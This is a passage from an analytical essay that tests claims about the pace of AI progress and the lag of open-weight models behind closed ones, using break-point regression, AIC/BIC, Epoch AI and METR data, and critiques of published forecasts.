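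Searching through many benchmarks and start dates for an acceleration makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an analyst checks 18 benchmarks, as Dborin did for the lag, and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant acceleration when nothing has changed. If the benchmarks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60%. Trying three start dates on each would raise it further. Benchmarks overlap in what they test, so the real chance is lower, but a reader who sees only the most striking chart can't tell how many others the analyst tried. The simplest protection is to choose the benchmark, window and rule before looking at the results. An analyst who hasn't done that can still report the speed for every reasonable window.

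### Testing for a change of speed

A proper test compares two descriptions of the same data. In the first, the frontier rises along one straight line:

score = a + b × t.

In the second, it follows two lines that join at a break date τ:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ).

The speed is b before the break and b + c after it. A computer tries many values of the break date τ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, so nobody picks the date by eye.

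Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have two more numbers to adjust. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each number. With n data points, k adjustable numbers and a total squared error of RSS, two common measures are

AIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n).

The description with the lower value is better. Here k is 2 for one line and 4 for two joined lines, because the break date counts as an adjustable number. Leaving it out would unfairly favor a break that the computer had searched for.

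Epoch AI applied this test to the overall frontier, which closed models have nearly always led. The data covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set records. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the record dates, where there would have been too few points to fit a line. The best-fitting break was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch rounds this 85% increase to 90% in its headline.

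The two-line fit had an AIC of 43.6 and a BIC of 47.0, compared with 48.8 and 50.4 for the one-line fit. It also had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 bootstrap samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The bootstrap gave 90% intervals for each result.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Speed after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
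| Ratio of the two speeds | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The acceleration looks real, since the interval for the ratio of the new rate of progress to the old one stays above 1. Its size and date are much less certain. Even four years of data are consistent with anything from a 30% speedup to a tripling, and with a break date anywhere in a 17-month span.

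### How well does Epoch's finding hold up?

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the interval for the date of the break ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before OpenAI released the first one. The method may explain the mismatch, because it fits two joined lines, which allow a change in slope but not a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused a jump in September, the best-fitting change in slope would come earlier.

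One of the 17 records also seems to have the wrong date. Epoch's table gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date in May 2024. In the May 2026 edition, the May version of that model scores only 127.3, and a version from September 2024 scores 132.8. o1-mini had passed that level by September, so I removed the Gemini record, which makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record-holder in June. Refitting the data with that correction moves the break to about mid-May 2024 and gives speeds of 8 points a year before it and 16 after, so the error had made the acceleration look slightly smaller.

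The early part of the series is the weakest. Its first four records all fall between December 2021 and March 2022, when the best score rose by nearly 15 points. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in May 2024, the frontier gained only 2.5 points. The rate of 8 points a year before the break is therefore an average of a steep rise and a long, nearly flat stretch. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 have very wide error margins, but reports that leaving those models out doesn't change the conclusion much.

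A single break is also a strong assumption. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous, but the original study didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) filled that gap by comparing eight descriptions, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from the coding benchmark WeirdML.

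To compare the curves fairly, Epoch fitted each one to the early part of a series, predicted the later scores, and measured the errors. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends to fit past noise does badly in this test because the noise doesn't continue. Epoch had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their predictions up to six months ahead, so it couldn't later pick the forecast length that gave the most interesting answer.

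Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. A separate line for reasoning models described the data best. It started higher than the line for other models and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once and then continued steadily at the new rate, or is still accelerating. The two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

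On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend could be hard to see. The three measures that showed acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models. Epoch therefore cautions that the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

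Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all four. One of them draws a sloping line from each record to the next instead of a flat step, because frequent releases can otherwise look like fast progress. Comparing results across methods like these is also useful for checking claims about open models, since their records come at very uneven intervals.

### The open frontier under the same test

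Epoch's studies cover the overall frontier, but the joined-lines test works equally well on open models. The May 2026 scores contain 20 records set by open models, counting GLM-5.1, from Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023 (109.3) to Kimi K2.6. A single line through them rises 14.0 points a year.

The best-fitting pair of joined lines shows a slowdown from about 15 points a year to 10, starting on 25 July 2025, when Qwen3-235B-A22B was released. Even that slowdown isn't convincing, because a single line has a lower AIC (by 1) and a lower BIC (by 3). With the break fixed at 8 April 2024, the date Epoch found for the overall frontier, the speed rises from 12.5 to 14.5 points a year, but the increase is smaller than its standard error.

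So these scores give no good evidence that the open frontier has accelerated since early 2023. They don't rule out a modest change either, because there are only 20 records, they depend on one another, and the oldest scores are the least certain.

Forecasts checked against held-back data support the same conclusion. A line through the 13 records up to DeepSeek-V3 rises by 12.7 points a year. Extended by 16 months, it gives 149.1 for 20 April 2026, 2.5 points below Kimi K2.6's actual score. Extending the surge from DeepSeek-V3 to Qwen3-235B-A22B instead gives 162, more than 10 points too high. Extending the stall of late 2025 gives 147.2, which is 4.4 points too low even though the forecast covers only 140 days. The long line was more than 6 points too low for both R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, but its later forecast was close because neither result was taken as the start of a new trend.

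The steady speed of the open frontier fits the history of the lag. When closed models were gaining about 8 points a year and open ones 14, the lag was shrinking by about nine months a year, by the formula in the first section. Epoch AI finds that the overall frontier has risen along a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. With both frontiers moving at the same speed, the lag should stay about the same on average. Closed models sped up, so open models went from catching up to keeping pace without any visible change in their own speed.

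### Comparisons that reverse with the window

The same problem affects the question of whether open models are improving faster than closed ones. This table shows how many points each frontier gained by 20 April 2026, using the May 2026 scores.

| Start date | Open gain | Closed gain | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | 18.5 | 14.9 | Open |
| 25 July 2025 | 5.8 | 9.6 | Closed |
| 1 December 2025 | 5.1 | 4.3 | Open |

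The result also depends on the end date. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, which raised closed models' gain since December from 4.3 points to 5.9. Over the shortest window, open models were improving faster than closed ones on Monday but more slowly by Thursday of the same week. A comparison in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) also gives opposite results over 7 months and 13 months.

METR's measurements are just as sensitive to the start date. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR reported that the length of task models can complete about half the time had doubled every 196 days for models from 2019 onward. The doubling time was 131 days for models from 2023 onward and 89 days for models from 2024 onward.

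| Models counted from | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |

Two people using the same measurements could therefore make two-year forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 20. The difference could reflect a real acceleration as well as the choice of window, because an acceleration would make doubling times shorter as the start date gets later. Epoch AI's joined-lines test on METR's data also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024. But the shortest doubling time comes from the shortest window, so it is also the least certain.

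METR's figures describe the leading models, most of them closed. For open models, the same kind of calculation gives the opposite pattern, with longer doubling times from later starting points. In the edition of METR's data that Epoch used, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B could handle tasks of 2.2 minutes in June 2024. DeepSeek-V3 reached 18 minutes in December, R1 reached 27 in January 2025, and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 54 in November. The doubling time up to Kimi K2 Thinking is 112 days from Qwen2-72B, 203 days from DeepSeek-V3 and 287 days from R1.

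On these numbers, open models slowed down as closed ones sped up, but this result depends on a handful of models with very wide margins of error. Kimi K2 Thinking's estimate ranges from 25 to 98 minutes, and at the upper end the doubling time from R1 would be 156 days instead of 287.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

Even a longer window can't show whether equal gains in ECI are equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability* argues that the size of an ECI point comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A constant 14 points a year would be accelerating progress if a point at 150 represents more capability than a point at 130, and a slowdown if it represents less.

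At the earlier conversion of five ECI points per doubling in task length, a gain of 14 points a year multiplies task length by about seven each year. If the best models could handle one-hour tasks at the start, their successors would handle seven-hour tasks after one year and 48-hour tasks after two. The same yearly gain in ECI points would therefore add 6 hours in the first year and 41 in the second.

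Neither scale is wrong, but anyone who claims acceleration has to say which one they are using. The essay also argues that benchmarks depend substantially on the models, and gives the acceleration of 2024 as an example. Developers train models for tasks that tests can measure, and evaluators write new tests for tasks that models can almost do. Acceleration on such tests may be real but still be weak evidence about capabilities that nobody measures.

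The lag avoids the first of these problems because it doesn't depend on how much improvement a point represents. "Open models are three months closer to the frontier than a year ago" is therefore a firmer claim than "open models are improving twice as fast", provided both dates fall at the same stage of the release cycle.

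## Do recent claims of rapid change survive these checks?

A claim about the pace of open models usually reaches the public as a single number. Seven questions, asked in this order, help a reader judge it. The first four require only the claim and some published scores, and many claims fail on those four.

1. Is the claim about the speed of open models, their lag behind closed ones, or the number of developers who reach a given level?
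2. Which tests does it use? Are they public or private, and are they the same at both ends of the comparison?
3. Which dates does it use? A lag on release day isn't comparable with one from later in the cycle.
4. Who chose the window, and when? The result should hold if the start or end moves by one record.
5. How uncertain is it? Three data points can't establish a trend, and neither can thirty that share the same few models.
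6. What else could have produced the same number? Common candidates are a revised index, a closed model that came out late, and a smaller lead at the start.
7. What does the claim predict? A useful prediction names an index, a date and a result that would count against it.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) presents 93 days as the time Kimi took to reach the level of a closed American model, and as a sign that the gap is narrowing. But 29 of those days passed after the weights came out, so the catch-up took 64 days. A single lag also can't show that the gap is narrowing without an earlier one for comparison.

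### Do open models catch up twice as fast in each era?

Cloutier and colleagues claimed in an August 2026 article for the research company SemiAnalysis that open models had halved their catch-up time with each generation. They divided the history of language models into three eras and used different tests for each.

The early scaling era runs from 2022 to 2024. Its four tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), short programming problems (HumanEval), trivia (TriviaQA) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro). The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024 and has harder tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam. The agentic era began in 2025, when models became good at long tasks involving tools. Its tests are Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking and DeepSWE, which cover software engineering, web research and office work.

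Within each era, Cloutier and colleagues set the best result to 100, scored the other models relative to it, and averaged the scores across tests with equal weight. They measured the closing time, which is how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. The first closing time in the table counts from 1 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column is a new calculation that divides the closing time by the average interval between leading closed releases in that era.

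| Era | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Closing time | Interval between closed releases | Closing time in closed releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
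| Agentic, other target | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

The argument for judging each era separately is sound. GSM8K can't be used to rank 2026 models, and 2023 models would fail nearly every task in DeepSWE. A single trend line through all the years would also hide the cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others copy it.

They also ran most of the benchmarks themselves, with open models set up as users would have run them at release, and chose newer tests for the agentic era to limit memorization. But changing the tests means that points from different eras can't be compared, a problem the ECI avoids by linking old tests to new ones.

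The lag in this claim is the time open models took to match the first closed model of an era. The closed frontier kept moving during that time, so an open model could match the target and still trail the frontier. When the May 2025 version of R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's o3 was already out and more than 4 points ahead of R1 on Epoch's scale. When Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, it was 6 points behind the best closed model.

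The choice of target within an era also changes the result. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek V3 (94.1) as matching GPT-4o (95.5), the last leading closed model of the early scaling era. Open models took seven and a half months to reach that match, less than half the time they took to match GPT-3.5 Turbo and a month less than they took to match o1-preview in the next era. If GPT-4o is the target for the first era, the time open models take to catch up rises from the first era to the second.

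For the agentic era, they use Opus 4.5 as the starting model because experts consider it the first reliable model for agentic work, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. They report that the closing time fell by half from the reasoning era with Opus 4.5 as the starting model, and by 29% with GPT-5.2. The era could also be dated from the general release of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in May 2025, which would change the starting model again.

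The first closing time may be too long. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, about ten points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7, so an earlier open model may have already matched GPT-3.5 Turbo. For example, if Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, had scored 76 on the same four tests, the first closing time would be under 14 months.

### Smaller leads at the start

Much of the fall from 17 months to 8.5 comes from closed models having a smaller lead at the start of the reasoning era. The first strong open model came out about equally late in both eras. Meta released Llama 2 70B 4.6 months after GPT-3.5 Turbo, and DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months after o1-preview. But R1 was only 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 for Llama 2.

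Open developers took another 12.2 months to close the first gap and 4.2 months to close the second, which was a third as large. They closed both at 2.9 points a month. The points come from different tests, so the exact match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that open developers were closing gaps any faster.

The smaller gap was still an achievement, because DeepSeek had learned to build a reasoning model within months of OpenAI. At its release, R1 matched o1-preview on the Progress Index. By that measure, the time to close the gap in the reasoning era is 4.3 months instead of 8.5. The series would then be about 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, which is one large drop followed by no improvement.

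Epoch's September 2026 scores show the same pattern on a single scale. The first open-weight developer took 15 months to reach a score of 125 but five to eight months to reach each of the five higher levels. The times for those five levels show no downward trend.

Closed laboratories are also releasing models more often, which is another reason for caution. In all three eras, open models took as long to match the starting model as closed laboratories, at the era's average pace, would have taken to release two to four more. If both sides release models faster, open models could match a given closed model sooner even if open developers stay the same number of models behind. Users still benefit from the shorter wait, but this weakens the case that open developers are overtaking closed ones.

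Three closing times are also very little data. Even in random order, three values would decrease at each step one time in six.

Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge some limits to their findings. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their agentic tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks. They also warn that models may be tuned to benchmarks.

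They consider whether longer safety testing at closed laboratories has made the latest closing time look too short, and reply that such delays aren't new. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited only 114 days before releasing Fable. This is a fair answer to the general objection, but neither GPT-4 nor Fable is a starting model in their comparison, so these two delays don't show how testing affected the three closing times.

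Open developers did copy the first reasoning models much sooner than they had matched the leading models of 2023. But the claim that the catch-up time keeps halving does not survive these checks, because it depends on the choice of starting models and tests. If the halving were a real pattern, open models would match the first model of the next era in 2.4 to 3 months. A fair test of that prediction would require naming the model and the tests before open developers catch up.

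### A forecast of zero lag on 3 December

The lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to it and forecast that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026.

A projected date like this is very sensitive to the points used to fit it. Using the same index in the same month, yaroslavvb found lags of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2. Dborin fitted different points, but these illustrate the problem. A line from V3 to V4 Pro reaches zero in mid-September 2026. A line from V3 to GLM-5.2, which was released less than two months after V4 Pro, reaches zero in late March 2027. Both lines also start from the 9.8-month peak, which Epoch's scores don't support.

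A straight line is also a poor model of a lag near zero because open developers have caught up partly by copying closed models. They would have to make the next advance themselves to bring the lag to zero. If the line continued for another month, it would put open models ahead of closed ones, and nothing about how they caught up suggests how they would take the lead.

Dborin didn't believe the forecast either, because his average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. If the coding lag, which fell by 13 or 14 months, was one of the 18, the other 17 must have grown by about 0.8 months on average to offset it. This fits his description of a moderate increase on most tests.

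On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, which is 3.1 months above the forecast and nearly two months below Dborin's flat average. The comparison is approximate because Raschka used the Progress Index and Artificial Analysis had changed the Intelligence Index since June. Still, the best closed and open models were 18 points apart on the Intelligence Index in late November, so it is very unlikely that the lag on that index was zero.

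The lag may still be shrinking despite the missed prediction. A lag can fall for years without following a straight line to zero, and the 93-day figure was measured on one day of a release cycle. The miss does show why Dborin's second calculation was useful, since a reader who saw only the first chart would have expected parity by Christmas, when the two together allowed for a lag of up to five months.

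### Will Chinese models fall nine months behind?

In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their Western competitors. Claims of slowing progress need the same checks as claims of acceleration.

The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast. According to the article, Mozilla had put the lag at three to six months in September, and it could grow to an estimated nine if the defenses against distillation hold back Chinese developers further. The article gives no method for the estimate and no date for reaching nine months. The forecast is also about Chinese models, some of which are closed, rather than all open-weight models.

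The Tom's Hardware article's figures on the current state of Chinese models come from several tests. It describes GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months as a gap in intelligence, but Epoch AI measured only cyber skills. AISI's earlier cyber estimate came from different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap is widening, even in cyber skills.

Tom's Hardware also cites the Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47, and notes that Chinese models had been competing at the frontier a few months earlier. But half of that 18-point gap came from the October revision of the index's method, which the article mentions.

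A nine-month lag would mean that open models had fallen further behind on some tests but not on others. In the spring, before the new restrictions, *How far behind are open models?* had already put the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, so nine months would be no change there. On the Progress Index, it would be almost three times the 93 days that Raschka measured.

By Raschka's measure, the claim can't come true before 2 June 2027. A lag grows by at most one day per day, so that is the earliest Kimi's lag could reach nine months, and only if nobody releases a better open-weight model before then. This is possible, because Moonshot's next flagship model may not come out before the middle of 2027 and Z.ai's may also be late. But one strong release from DeepSeek, Alibaba or an American developer before that date would keep the lag under nine months.

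### Causes are not measurements

The case for a slowdown consists mostly of evidence about what might cause one. Limits on distillation and rented computing power are good reasons to expect a longer lag, but they don't show that the lag has grown.

Still, knowing the causes lets us predict when and where a slowdown should appear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to have an effect first, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Distilled answers are most useful in post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks and which developers rely on for updates between flagship releases. The limits on rented computing power should matter more for pretraining, the long and expensive stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities.

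Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm, told VOA that the effect would differ between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centers with Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese hardware. If the chip rule is the main cause of a slowdown, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind than Z.ai and DeepSeek. If distillation is the main cause, smaller updates should get worse before any flagship model is late.

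Companies will also look for ways around the limits. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use, according to The Business Times. The same person said Moonshot was trying harder to rent computing power in Europe. If this single source is right, estimates based on Moonshot's current suppliers may overstate how much the restrictions will hurt it.

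Funding problems could cause the same slowdown. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight laboratories would have trouble getting funding, possibly before the end of the year, and that their models' capabilities would show the effect three to nine months later. He also predicted that changes to distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. If funding problems began in December 2026, their effect would appear between March and September 2027, when the chip rule should also be affecting flagship models. A longer lag in summer 2027 would therefore not be enough to identify the cause.

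### Why the excitement keeps coming back

In February 2026, just after Z.ai released GLM-5, Lambert wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that this kind of excitement about open models returns every four to six months. He had expected the large American laboratories to pull further ahead because they spend much more on research, data and computing power. He was impressed that open developers had kept pace, but he didn't think they were closing the gap.

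His main reason was that indexes make the best open models look closer than they are. An average over many tests can hide a very bad result on one of them, so his team at Ai2 argued against averaging its own test results when presenting its models. He also thought that closed laboratories had a better sense of which capabilities matter to users, and that developers could train toward public benchmarks too easily. He expected coding to be an exception, because developers have plenty of public code to train on and a computer can check the results. Dborin's calculation four months later fits that expectation well, since the lag fell sharply in coding and grew slowly elsewhere.

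However, Lambert offered no measurement of his own. After Kimi K3 arrived, he wrote in his newsletter Interconnects in July that the gap had fallen from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. He based this on Moonshot's release materials and early test results, before the weights were public. Raschka's release-day lag of 95 days for Kimi K3 supports the new estimate at that moment. But that was the low point of a cycle, so the average lag could still be longer.

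ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a translated Chinese blog post from September, concludes from GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max that the progress of Chinese models is accelerating. Those three models came out within about two months, which is far too short a period to show acceleration. The post also says that Chinese models are still a full generation behind Fable 5 and that the gap may soon widen.

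In early November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again that week. Its evidence included Kimi K3.1 Pro's win over GPT-6 Astra on one test of financial research. The warning about nine months came about three weeks later. In between, the lag grew by one day each day because no open or closed model changed it.

Open developers release major models often enough to prompt many claims of rapid change. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, lists 18 key open-weight models released from February 2023 to August 2026. These releases fell in 17 different months, or about one every two and a half months. The rhythm that Lambert describes would arise even if only some of them attracted attention.

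If people get excited after most strong releases whether or not the lag is shrinking, their excitement is almost no evidence that it is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the lag is shrinking. Suppose also that a strong release causes excitement 90% of the time if the lag is shrinking and 80% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the excitement should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to

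0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 33%.

On Lambert's schedule, the next round should come between March and May 2027, four to six months after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. If a better open-weight model came out on 4 April, 64 days behind the frontier, the lag would fall by 70% overnight, from the 214 days Kimi's had reached the day before. The fair comparison is between release days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was also 64 days behind when its weights came out, so open models would be no closer to the frontier than they were in November.
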